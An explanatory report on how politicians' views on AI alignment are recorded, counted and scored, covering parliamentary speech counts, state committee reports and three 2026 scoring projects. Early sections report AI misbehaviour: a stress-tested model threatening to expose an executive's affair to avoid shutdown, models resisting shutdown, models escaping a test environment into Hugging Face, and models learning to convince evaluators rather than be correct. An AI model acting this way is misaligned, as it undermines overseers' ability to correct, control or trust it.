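# Politicians' Stated Views on AI Alignment: How They Are Recorded, How They Compare with Public Opinion, and Whether They Shape Policy

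## What counts as a policymaker's position on AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems pursue the aims their designers and users intend, even when the systems become very capable. It began as a research topic and has become a political one. In May 2023 scientists and technology executives signed an open letter that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Representative Ted Lieu of California also signed it, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say*. By September 2026 dozens of members of the US Congress were promoting proposals to regulate AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

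A policymaker's stated position on alignment is what they have said, signed, sponsored or voted for on the record, which may differ from what they privately believe. Stated positions are easy to misread because little of what politicians say about AI concerns alignment, though they say a lot about AI.

### The alignment problem

Developers train modern AI models on large amounts of human language and other data, rather than programming them like ordinary software. They then use feedback to push the models towards outputs that people rate as helpful. According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, this feedback generally improves a model but can also cause misalignment by teaching it to optimise for the wrong thing.

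The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two ways this can happen. Sometimes the goal developers set only approximates the one they have in mind. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones. In other cases, the system learns the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In training, getting the coin and going to that spot had required the same behaviour, so the researchers could not tell from good results which goal the agent had learned.

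A failure involving a coin in a game matters little, but the same kind of failure is worrying in a system with access to email, money or computer networks. CSIS describes a test by the AI company Anthropic in which a model in a simulated firm read that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and then threatened to reveal the affair. CSIS stresses that such cases are deliberate stress tests, and that no study has shown a deployed model to have a lasting aim hostile to human control. But according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*, OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment, connected to the internet and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers share code.

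Misalignment means that an AI system's own behaviour departs from what people intended. It is easy to confuse with ordinary error, such as a chatbot getting a date wrong, and with misuse, such as a person using a chatbot to plan an attack, where the system may be doing exactly what its user asked. The most extreme concern about misalignment is existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. A politician can take alignment seriously without believing that this risk is real.

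A senator who promises to "make AI safe" may be thinking of voter databases rather than catastrophic risks, because "AI safety" has more than one meaning. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, found that some uses of the phrase by researchers cover the prevention of any harm from AI, including bias and loss of privacy, while others cover only catastrophic risks from future systems. They argue for the broad sense.

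### The AI issues politicians mention more often

In April 2026 a House subcommittee held a roundtable on AI, and its members' questions fairly illustrate the mix of concerns. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) reproduces an account of the event. One member worried about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots. Another asked about a ban on AI pornography that uses a real person's likeness, a third raised energy use, and a fourth asked how districts could attract AI firms. Eli Crane, a Republican from Arizona, asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". John McGuire, a Republican from Virginia, feared that an AI system might stop US forces from taking lethal action because it had reached a "moral" conclusion of its own. McGuire's worry is about alignment by the definition above, because the system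 would be overriding its users' intentions, though few people would group it with Crane's.

Federal documents also rarely mention misalignment. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) analysed 684 enacted and proposed documents from January 2020 to 20 January 2026, each of which a language model had scored for its treatment of 24 kinds of risk. Only 38 documents, under 6 per cent, mentioned AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, and 10 of those described countermeasures in any detail. By comparison, 332 mentioned security flaws in AI systems, 251 mentioned the dangers of an AI race and 184 mentioned privacy. Dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons, appeared in 123, which fits CSIS's remark that policymakers know more about misuse than about misalignment. The count gives a narrow bill the same weight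 as a major executive order, and it ends before the alarm of late 2026.

In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) studied speeches about AI and work in 33 national parliaments and found that job displacement and lost income made up 53.1 per cent of the threats speakers described. A perfectly aligned system could still take a worker's job, so these concerns don't show what a politician thinks about alignment.

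Child safety bills are harder to classify. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports that a House subcommittee advanced more than a dozen bills on online harms to children, including harms from chatbots. A chatbot that harms a child is surely not doing what its developer intended, but the bills' remedies included disclosure and age checks, which would do little about a system that evades human control. Calls to halt data centre construction are also hard to classify, because a halt would slow AI development but a legislator may want one because of electricity bills. News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) judged that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November 2026 elections was one on power costs.

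A tally of speeches that mention China would group together politicians who want different things on AI. The Republican House speaker, Mike Johnson, warned that emergency regulation would "lose the race to China". Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, wanted urgent talks with China on safety guardrails and testing.

### What a politician can back

An alignment agenda is a proposal for what to do about the problem. Five kinds come up repeatedly, and they would require very different things of companies.

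**Research funding** is the least demanding policy to support. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, leads the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million that makes grants of up to £1 million and occasionally more. Its backers include public bodies in Canada and Australia as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, which suggests that leading developers do not find this agenda threatening. A UK government press release quotes the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, calling alignment urgent and under-resourced. People can also support this funding without fearing AI. At the April roundtable, Robert Atkinson, founder of a technology think tank, told members he did not think AI would kill us and then urged the government to "seriously fund AI safety research".

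**Disclosure duties** require developers to publish what they do about severe risks, usually in a document called a safety framework. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus forming around this approach. The approach is limited because a company can comply by accurately describing a weak precaution.

**Mandatory testing or licensing** goes further, since someone other than the developer examines the model or must give permission. In August 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that developers of advanced models register with a federal agency, which could audit the models and issue licences. Whether a testing proposal addresses alignment depends on what the test is for. Senator Amy Klobuchar's 2026 proposal for testing with government experts targeted nuclear and biological threats that AI makes possible, and a model could pass such a test and still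 be misaligned.

Two kinds of shutdown power are nicknamed a "kill switch", and WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes both. A bill from Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran would require companies to keep the means to suspend their own systems. The Frontier Act, as introduced in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". Models in staged tests have resisted shutdown, so either version helps only if the switch works on a system that acts against it.

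**A pause or ban** would stop some development altogether. The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently prohibit superintelligence, roughly AI that greatly exceeds human ability across most mental work. It would also pause the most advanced development until a new department had set safety rules, and then require federal approval before deployment, according to Boston 25 News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. A member might therefore sign the bill to support the ban, the pause or the licensing scheme. Descriptions of the bill's scope also differ. The sponsors' summary, released in early September, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance. The House bill, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, refers to AI that surpasses human abilities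 across most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Systems that only match people, which is what most writers mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI), are covered by the first wording but may not be covered by the second.

### Why "pro-regulation" identifies none of these

A legislator who favours regulating AI may well be thinking of protecting creative work rather than of alignment. In the speeches that Chueri and Törnberg studied, the largest topic under "regulation and restriction" was copyright and the protection of creative work and media, at 36.1 per cent.

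A politician's support for regulating advanced models is only limited evidence of their position on alignment. The draft Great American AI Act paired a federal safety framework with preemption, which would block state laws on the same subject. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the framework the best proposed at the federal level, but the draft as a whole harmful as written because of the preemption. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the preemption would last three years and focus on state laws about model development. A member of Congress could support the draft to get the federal safety rules or to get rid of California's, and opponents likewise divide between those who object to the federal rules and those who object to losing the state ones.

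People who oppose one agenda may support another. IBM urged lawmakers in 2024 to avoid licensing and to make developers and users legally liable for the harm they cause. President Trump has said he favours kill switches while warning that burdensome rules could make the United States lose the technology race. A score that runs from "against regulation" to "for regulation" does not show which agenda someone supports.

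### Awareness, concern, policy and salience

A politician's preferred policy, even when stated exactly, is only one part of their position. The other parts, which should be considered separately, are awareness that very advanced AI may come, concern about what it would do, and salience, which is how much the issue matters to the politician compared with other issues.

Ruth Calder, an invented member of the US House, reads widely and expects AGI within ten years, so her awareness is high. Her concern is also high, since she thinks there is a real chance that people will lose control of it. The policies she supports are mild. She would fund research and make companies publish safety frameworks, but she opposes licensing because she believes it would entrench the largest firms, and she opposes a pause because she thinks it would let China take the lead. The issue's salience is low for her. She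 sits on the agriculture committee, two hospitals in her district have closed, and she would trade her vote on any AI bill for money to reopen one of them.

Calder's position on AI looks different depending on the source, though none of the readings contains a factual mistake. In a survey that asks whether she worries about AI, she looks alarmed. A search of her speeches finds almost nothing on the subject. Checking her name against the sponsors of a ban makes her look like an opponent of AI safety.

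Politicians also combine awareness, concern and policy commitments in other ways. Crane's question at the roundtable, which he prefaced by saying that AI was not going anywhere, was evidence of concern but committed him to no policy. In 2024 Lieu was worried about AI giving out instructions for chemical or biological weapons, but said he was "still gathering data" on how to prevent it. A legislator who expects AGI soon and looks forward to it would have high awareness and no concern.

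Chueri and Törnberg's parliamentary data show the separation on a larger scale, though for work and not for alignment. Party families differed only modestly in how often they discussed AI and work, but far more in what they said about it. Among speeches with a clear diagnosis, roughly nine in ten from the radical left presented AI as a threat, compared with about a third from mainstream right parties. A party's diagnosis also did not determine the remedy it favoured. Social democrats mentioned threat and opportunity about equally often, but still leaned towards investment and adoption.

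### What each kind of record costs

What a record reveals depends partly on what the politician paid to make it, and for bills and votes that depends on procedure.

A member of the US Congress introduces a bill in the House of Representatives or the Senate, and a committee normally decides whether to take it up. Both chambers must pass the same text before the president signs or vetoes it. Congress can override a veto only by a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

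In the UK Parliament, the House of Commons and the House of Lords each debate a bill, scrutinise it in detail and vote on it, and they must normally agree on the wording. The monarch then gives royal assent, now a formality, and the bill becomes an Act.

The table runs from the cheapest record to the most expensive. The order is a judgement about incentives, not a measurement.

| Record | Cost to the politician | How public | What it leaves unclear |
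|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous survey answer | Almost none | Only totals appear | Who holds the view, and whether they would act on it |
| Speech, interview or post | Low: the politician picks the words and the audience | Public | Which policy follows, if any |
| Signature on a statement | Low to moderate: the words are someone else's and opponents can quote them | Public, with a name attached | Whether the signer accepts every line |
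| Bill | Moderate for the sponsor, who commits to a text; less for a cosponsor, who adds a name to it | Public and permanent | Whether the member expects it to pass |
| Vote | Usually highest: it can change the law and anger allies | Public when the chamber records names | Which part of the bill decided it |

An anonymous answer may come closer to a politician's private belief than a speech does, because it gives the politician little reason to posture. However, many politicians won't respond even when doing so takes little effort. When a reporter for the news outlet NOTUS emailed every member of Congress to check a classification of their views, ten agreed to an interview and 38 sent statements, according to *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*.

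The order also changes with circumstances. Sponsoring a bill carries less political risk when nobody expects a vote on it, as was the case in September 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found three Senate efforts and no timetable for any of them. The risk also depends on party. After Trump called the idea of AI destroying the world a "hoax", a Republican who voiced that fear risked a quarrel with the president, but progressive Democrats risked very little by doing so.

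Votes carry more political risk than any other record of a politician's position, but they are scarce on this subject and often hard to interpret. In 2024 Lieu and a colleague put a requirement for human involvement in any nuclear launch decision into the annual defence policy bill. Members voting on that bill were also voting on the rest of the year's defence policy, so the tally could not show what they thought about AI.

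## Measuring how much attention politicians pay to AI risk

Politicians rarely vote on AI alignment, so researchers usually gauge their attention to it by studying what they say. The simplest method is to count mentions of AI in a legislature's records. This count measures attention, which is a rough guide to how important legislators consider the issue. Measuring what individual members believe requires scoring each person's statements, as *What Washington Says About AGI* does.

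### How the counting works

Chueri and Törnberg's study of 33 parliaments shows how this attention can be measured on a large scale. They first collected plenary debates from each country's lower or only house from January 2023 to April 2026. After leaving out procedural remarks and anything said by the chair, they had 1,514,950 speeches. They then searched these using a dictionary, a list of words and phrases that covered AI, automation and related technologies in many languages, and found 19,411 matching speeches.

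Dividing the second number by the first gives a share of 1.28 per cent. That share rose by about 60 per cent, from 1.06 per cent in 2023 to 1.70 per cent in the first four months of 2026, but more than 98 in every 100 speeches were still unrelated to AI.

Dividing mentions of AI by the total number of speeches matters because a parliament that sits for more days will produce more mentions even if its members care no more about AI. The result also depends on which speeches the total includes. *Politics of Feelings* (2026), a study of emotion in congressional speech, uses the Congressional Record, the official transcript of both chambers. It excludes duplicates, speeches of fewer than ten words and purely procedural interventions such as adjournment motions, which leaves 1,766,113 speeches from 1973 to 2024. Suppose a chamber's record has 10,000 entries, of which 4,000 are procedural and 90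 of the rest mention AI. AI's share is 0.9 per cent of all entries but 1.5 per cent of the substantive ones, and a researcher could honestly report either figure.

Researchers also have to decide what to count. *Concept Navigation and Classification via Open-Source Large Language Model Processing* (2025) uses a collection of European Parliament debates that mention AI, which can be counted as 133 debates, 5,019 speeches or 19,538 sentences. The University of Helsinki's *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis* describes a project to show how British MPs talked about AI. The researchers had expected to need only a few lines of code, but half a year later they were writing about the many decisions involved, including which speeches to filter out and which common words to ignore.

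### Why "AI safety" is a poor search term

The choice of search terms causes the most trouble when the subject is alignment. Of the five remarks in the table below, the first three are invented and the last two are real. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports one of the real remarks, a question from Representative Jill Tokuda. The other is Crane's, from the April roundtable.

| Remark | Contains "AI safety" | About losing control of AI, or being destroyed by it |
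|---|---|---|
| "Parents want an AI safety law that keeps chatbots away from children." | Yes | No |
| "AI safety begins with labelling fake election videos." | Yes | No |
| "This AI safety bill covers models that resist being switched off." | Yes | Yes |
| Tokuda asks whether a state's "loss of control" could produce an independent superintelligent actor | No | Yes |
| Crane asks whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction" | No | Yes |

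A search for "AI safety" returns three remarks, but only one is relevant, so its precision (the share of results that are relevant) is one third. Three of the five remarks are relevant and the search found one of them, so its recall (the share of relevant remarks it finds) is also one third. The total of three is correct only because the search included two irrelevant remarks and missed two relevant ones. Checking the total without reading the remarks would not reveal these errors.

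A longer list of search terms helps up to a point. Adding "loss of control" or "superintelligence" would find Tokuda's question. But Crane used no technical vocabulary, and searching for "destruction" to find Crane's remarks would also bring in speeches about missiles and floods.

Real debates show the same problem. In a Commons exchange in May 2026, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained that pre-release analysis by the AI Security Institute had not stopped the chatbot Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. A search for the institute's name or for "pre-release" testing would find her remark, but it had nothing to do with a system escaping control. References to the institute also stopped matching "AI safety" when the government changed its name from the AI Safety Institute, although its work continued. In the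 United States, JD Supra's *AI Trends for 2026* told companies with consumer platforms to expect closer oversight of their "safety practices", after senators had written to technology firms about harms from chatbots and proposed restricting children's access to them.

A better method is to search broadly and then read the results. Chueri and Törnberg used a language model to classify all 19,411 speeches, and it labelled 5,317 as being about work. The model's labels matched a human coder's on 97.8 per cent of 538 test speeches, and a second coder's on 85.8 per cent of 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty. The same method would also work for speeches about losing control of AI. Its main weakness is that no later step can recover a speech that the initial dictionary search missed.

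### What the published counts contain

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) lists 1,889 mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries in 2024, 21.3 per cent more than in 2023 and over nine times the 2016 figure. These are raw totals, so part of the rise may reflect legislatures producing more text. The level is also hard to interpret, because Chueri and Törnberg's search found about 5,800 speeches a year, three times as many, in fewer than half as many countries. Their figure is probably higher because they counted individual speeches and used a broader list of terms.

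The policymaking section of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* measures attention to AI in the US Congress by the number of witnesses at AI-related hearings, which went from 5 in 2017 to 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. It has no separate count for AI risk. Stanford HAI sorts the witnesses into twelve subject areas, which include energy, health, privacy and national security but not loss of control. A witness who testified about loss of control would probably fall under "general AI governance", the largest category.

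None of these totals separates mentions of "AGI", "superintelligence" or "extinction" from other talk of AI. In the British Parliament, such mentions can cluster, and a count of "superintelligence" in Hansard, the official transcript, would jump in January and early February 2026. The House of Lords debated superintelligence and the risk of extinction on 8 January, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary records. Three weeks later Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked what the government planned to do about an international moratorium on superintelligent AI, and on 3 February Baroness Berger asked when ministers expected superintelligence to arrive.

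Some of that jump would reflect organised campaigning. Parallel Parliament records that Lord Hunt opened the moratorium debate by thanking the campaign group ControlAI for its support. According to Westminster Brief's *AI Safety*, the MP who opened a Westminster Hall debate on AI safety in December 2025 thanked two people from PauseAI, another campaign group, for help in preparing. Members who accept such help may be sincere, but several speeches prompted by one organisation are weaker evidence that concern is spreading than the same number from members who reached the subject separately. A debate also obliges the government to reply, and a word count would include that reply as a further sign of interest. For example, Lord Leong, answering Baroness Berger for the government, told peers that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, according to Parallel Parliament.

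### Who testified in the Senate, and what they emphasised

Hearing transcripts show how politicians talk about AI and who they hear from. For *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) read the transcripts of six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach grouped passages, most about three lines long, into recurring themes.

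The witnesses included the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic and senior figures from Microsoft, IBM and Nvidia. Leach writes that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", and at one point gives the industry's share as ten of sixteen, but the study's own witness list supports a weaker claim. Of the 21 people on it, Leach classes eight as technology industry only. Three more combine industry with research, and two used to work in the industry. The other eight are academics, media representatives and one state official, and no trade union or consumer group appears on the list.

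Leach found three dominant framings, which industry witnesses introduced and senators took up. One was that AI will bring enormous benefits. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he hoped AI would one day help cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At the next hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without mentioning that limitation.

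Another framing was that AI is inevitable. "The AI genie is already out of the bottle," said William Dally of Nvidia, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. This framing bears most directly on alignment, because there is little point in debating a pause if nobody can stop development. Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only "a couple of years away", but said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." A search for "pause" would correctly count this remark as attention to the idea, although the remark did not express support. Leach concludes that Blumenthal was unwilling to consider regulation that would slow development or limit the companies' power. That seems too strong, since Blumenthal proposed licences for advanced models in the same year.

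In the last framing, which Leach calls AI nationalism, American companies build technology that carries American values, and regulation might give China the advantage. This framing has lasted, and Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) found Republicans citing the race with China to support mineral refining and coal, while Democrats cited it to criticise the Trump administration.

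Leach looked for widely shared ideas and for ones that favour industry, and gives representative examples rather than frequencies. The study therefore can't show how much of the 15 hours dealt with loss of control. The senators did hear about it, and two of their witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems.

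### What state committees left out

Reports by US state committees on AI almost never mention loss of control. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) examined all 18 reports they could find. They recorded every explicit mention of a risk and matched it to the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue built from 65 research documents. A warning that someone's data might leak counted as a mention, but "data privacy is important" did not. They then compared the share of state reports that mentioned each risk with the share of research documents that did.

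| Risk | State reports | Research documents |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 13% (16% in the paper's table) | 57% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 0% | 48% |
| Loss of human agency | 5% | 33% |
| Lack of transparency | 50% | 33% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 50% | 17% |

The paper gives two inconsistent figures for cyberattacks and weapons. The table is probably right, because three out of 18 reports is 16.7 per cent and no whole number of reports out of 18 gives 13 per cent. The gap is large with either figure.

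Part of the difference comes from the choice of documents. The repository's compilers picked research meant to classify AI's risks, while the state committees had broader jobs. Eleven of the 18 reports gave economic growth as a motive for the committee's work, and ten gave better government services. Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge this asymmetry. The reports also ranged from 5 to 100 pages, and the shorter ones had less room for unusual risks.

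None of the 18 state reports mentioned AI pursuing its own goals, but 18 is a small sample. Hung and colleagues found that under 6 per cent of federal AI documents mentioned it. If state reports mentioned it at the same rate, there would still be about a one in three chance that none of the 18 would. State committees may therefore care about misalignment as much as federal officials do.

The people the committees consulted may have influenced the reports, as Leach suspects happened in the Senate. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from industry and three from civic groups. Migineishvili and colleagues also found that some reports treated AI's spread as unavoidable, much as the Senate's witnesses had.

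### The reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly and wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist, publicly agreed and put the chance of this happening within ten years at more than 10 per cent.

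Lawmakers responded within days. Rozen reported for Reuters that the reaction was broader than it had been to earlier warnings from AI company staff, and that it included members who rarely engage forcefully on AI. Democrats led the response, among them Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the committee that allocates federal money, and Senators Chris Murphy and Mark Kelly. Fewer Republicans joined. Representative Anna Paulina Luna called for a special session of the House on AI, and Senator Ted Cruz spoke on television about legislation on "catastrophic risks".

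Most of the methods described so far would have missed much of this burst of comment on AI risk, which was one of the year's biggest. The House was in recess that week, so its members posted on X and gave no floor speeches. A count based on the Congressional Record would have shown little House activity.

The burst shows that many members had heard the warning and thought it worth responding to in public. It also put a first statement on the record for those who had said little about AI before. It is much weaker evidence that Coxon changed anyone's mind, because several members were already working on AI or had other reasons to comment. Cruz was already working on a bill with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, and Thune had told Reuters in July that the work had been under way for some time. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar had announced their proposed ban on superintelligence the week before.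 In letters to OpenAI, Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley asked about the Hugging Face breach and other misbehaviour by the company's AI agents. Murphy and Kelly were possible presidential candidates, so they had their own reasons to comment on the week's biggest story.

A spike in mentions also can't show how long the interest will last. A better measure would count the members who spoke, so that one talkative senator could not inflate the figure, and how many of them raised the subject again months later, when it was out of the news. It would also look at how members used the time they controlled, such as by holding hearings. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quoted the journalist Eric Michael Garcia complaining of "almost zero hearings" on how AI threatens security, privacy and jobs. That is hard to reconcile with Stanford HAI's count of 102 witnesses in 2025, unless most of those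 hearings were about something other than threats. In the same article, Paul Williams, who runs a policy group called the Center for Public Enterprise, said that the Senate committee responsible for commerce and technology, which Cruz chairs, had no AI hearings scheduled for the next four months.

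## Turning public statements into scores

Three projects in the first half of 2026 went beyond counting mentions of AI and gave individual US politicians a score or a label based on their public record. One found no difference between Republicans and Democrats, while the other two found a very large one. Most of the disagreement comes from what each project chose to measure. Some may come from error, because none published the reliability tests researchers normally run on such scores.

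### How each project scored politicians

*What Washington Says About AGI* appeared in January 2026 on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. Its author spent about $300 using two language models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by Anthropic, searched the web for every member of Congress and collected quotations about AI. GPT-4o, made by OpenAI, then gave the members three scores.

One score measured how "AGI-pilled" a member was, slang for taking the prospect of AGI seriously. Another measured concern about existential risk, and GPT-4o was told to look for fears about humanity and not only about the United States. The last measured focus on China, with 0 for a member who never mentioned it, 50 for one who treated it as one reason among others, and 100 for one who gave it as the only reason and took the race seriously. The author plotted the scores against each member's ideology rating from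 GovTrack, a website that tracks Congress.

Claude found no substantial quotations for 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, and the author left them off the plots. The author judged about 20 of the others to be AGI-pilled. The published list has 21 names: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders, an independent.

In June 2026 NOTUS published results from a database that its journalist Anusha Mathur had built by hand. Mathur collected statements and bills from as many members as possible and sorted the members by their general attitude to AI. Those who had sponsored a bill for stronger safeguards or spoken sceptically about AI usually went into the "critical" category. Those who had argued for deregulation to advance AI usually went into "positive", and those in the centre went into "mixed". Mathur then emailed every member to ask whether they agreed with their category,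 and changed some categories in response.

Mathur found enough material to label 256 members. Nearly 70 per cent of the Republicans were labelled positive and fewer than 15 per cent critical. Among Democrats, nearly 60 per cent were labelled critical and fewer than 15 per cent positive. The article's party counts (134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents) add up to 255, but the missing member would change either party's percentages by less than one point.

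*What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026), a forecast by the consultancy Penta, covers candidates as well as sitting members. Six states held primaries on 2 June for 79 House and Senate seats. Penta scored the incumbents and anyone polling above 40 per cent in a two-person primary or above 25 per cent in a larger one, 161 people in all. The scale ran from -100 ("shut it down") to +100 ("unleash the AI"). Penta drew on campaign websites, press coverage and social media, but it published no individual scores and no rule for turning a candidate's statements into a number.

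Penta then simulated the elections 10,000 times. Each time, it picked a winner for every seat, giving better odds to candidates favoured by a betting market and professional forecasters, and averaged the winners' scores. These averages ranged from -20 to -10, with a mean of -15. Penta concluded that there was "essentially no scenario" in which these primaries would produce a group with a net positive view of AI.

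The number of simulations makes this sound more certain than it is. The simulations vary who wins, but every candidate keeps the same score in all of them. If Penta had scored everyone 15 points too low, the true mean would be zero, and running more simulations would not reveal the mistake.

The mean also depends heavily on the mix of parties. Democrats averaged -31 and Republicans +34, so a group three-quarters Democratic would score about -15, while an evenly divided group would score +1.5. Of the 161 candidates, 111 were Democrats, and 67 of those were in California. The -15 therefore mostly reflects which states were voting, and Penta notes that the Democratic tilt lowers the result.

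### Why the projects disagree about party

The AGI-pilled list records awareness of AGI, not concern about it, so it groups together members who want opposite things. Representative Nancy Mace, a Republican, argued for speed when she warned that if the United States fell behind China, all other risks would "seem tame by comparison". Representative Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, argued for caution with her question about loss of control. Both count equally towards the finding that awareness of AGI is not partisan.

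The brief notes beside the 21 names show the same difference. In the notes, nine of the ten Democrats were at least somewhat concerned about safety, compared with four of the ten Republicans. Two of those four were doubtful cases, because Senator Mike Rounds was marked "somewhat" and Representative Dan Crenshaw "maybe." Nearly all the other Republicans were on the list only because they wanted to win a race with China. In the full plots, too, most of the members with the highest existential-risk scores were Democrats, and the most conservative members were more likely to care only about China.

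NOTUS and Penta did not measure awareness of AGI. Mathur's examples of a critical record included sponsorship of a bill to protect states' power to regulate AI, and a warning from Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, that without new rules the executive branch could "run roughshod" over privacy. The example of a positive record was an article by Senator Mike Lee, a Republican, in favour of easier permits for AI infrastructure. A member could hold any of these views while thinking AGI was a fantasy. Penta's chart labels the ends of its scale "maximum regulation" and "minimum regulation", so it measures something close to what Mathur measured.

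The gap between the parties is smaller on a broader measure. OpenPolicy AI's *All Politicians* gives each of the 100 senators a percentage for how well their record fits five AI principles from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Safety is part of one principle, and the others cover inclusive growth, fairness, transparency and accountability. The indicators listed in OpenPolicy AI's *Our Scoring Formula* include worker training and small businesses' access to AI, which few senators of either party oppose. The published scores average 75 per cent for Democrats and 67 per cent for Republicans.

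| Project | What it measured | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What Washington Says About AGI* | Takes AGI seriously | 10 members | 10 members |
| Same project, among those 20 | At least somewhat concerned about safety | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| NOTUS | Critical of AI in general | Nearly 60% | Under 15% |
| Penta | Support for regulation (-100) or for freedom from it (+100) | -31 | +34 |
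| OpenPolicy AI | Fit with OECD principles | 75% | 67% |

On Penta's single scale, a candidate who wanted mandatory tests for advanced models and faster permits for data centres might score near zero, as might a candidate with no opinion on AI. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each policy proposal separate scores on five aims, including safety, national security and competition policy.

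### Hawley and Sanders in three schemes

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri looks like an exception among Republicans in two of the schemes and like a typical Republican in another. *What Washington Says About AGI* classes him as both AGI-pilled and concerned about safety, citing his statement that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist." The statement shows hostility to a certain vision of technology, but it is weak evidence of what he expects AI to be able to do. NOTUS names him as a prominent Republican who has attracted attention for his forceful attacks on AI. In OpenPolicy AI's table, however, he scores 78 per cent, lower than 25 other Republican senators.

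Sanders is harder to place. The LessWrong author put him at the top of the AGI-pilled list and noted his concern for safety. NOTUS calls him a critic of big technology firms and mentions the bill he sponsored for a moratorium on data centres. But it also cites a video whose caption, written by Sanders, says that AI is not inherently bad and that what matters is who controls it and for what purpose. Both the bill and the caption are accurate evidence, but a coder who found only the bill would label him differently from one who found only the caption.

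OpenPolicy AI gives Sanders 80 per cent, the same as Tommy Tuberville, a conservative Republican from Alabama. It gives John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, 100 per cent. OpenPolicy AI does not claim that these scores measure support for restricting AI, but readers could easily take them that way and conclude that Thune favours restrictions more than Sanders does, even though Sanders sponsored a bill to ban superintelligence.

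The percentages are often based on very few statements. OpenPolicy AI's *Jon Ossoff* gives the Georgia Democrat 80 per cent for safety and 50 per cent for accountability, each based on one statement. OpenPolicy AI's *Christopher Murphy* shows 100 per cent for fairness and for transparency but 50 per cent for safety. The LessWrong author, by contrast, placed Murphy among the members who take AGI seriously and are somewhat worried about safety.

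Thin evidence probably also explains why so many senators have the same score. Thirty-four of the 100 score exactly 80 per cent. Another eight score 30 per cent, each with a stated confidence of 26 per cent, including Ted Cruz and Mike Lee as well as two Democrats, Tammy Baldwin and Tina Smith. These eight scores probably match because the formula gives the same value to one or two pieces of evidence the senators share, such as a vote, not because their views are identical. OpenPolicy AI uses Claude only to classify the evidence and calculates the scores by fixed arithmetic. This makes the scores easy to trace but doesn't make up for missing evidence.

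### Whether two coders would agree

Two people can read the same statements and give a politician different labels, so researchers have a second coder repeat some of the work and measure how often the two coders agree.

When a category is rare, the raw percentage of agreement can make a coding scheme look more reliable than it is. Suppose two coders review the same 100 members and each decides that ten of them take AGI seriously, but only five names appear on both lists. The coders agree on those five and on the 85 whom neither picked, so their agreement is 90 per cent even though they disagree about half of the names on each list.

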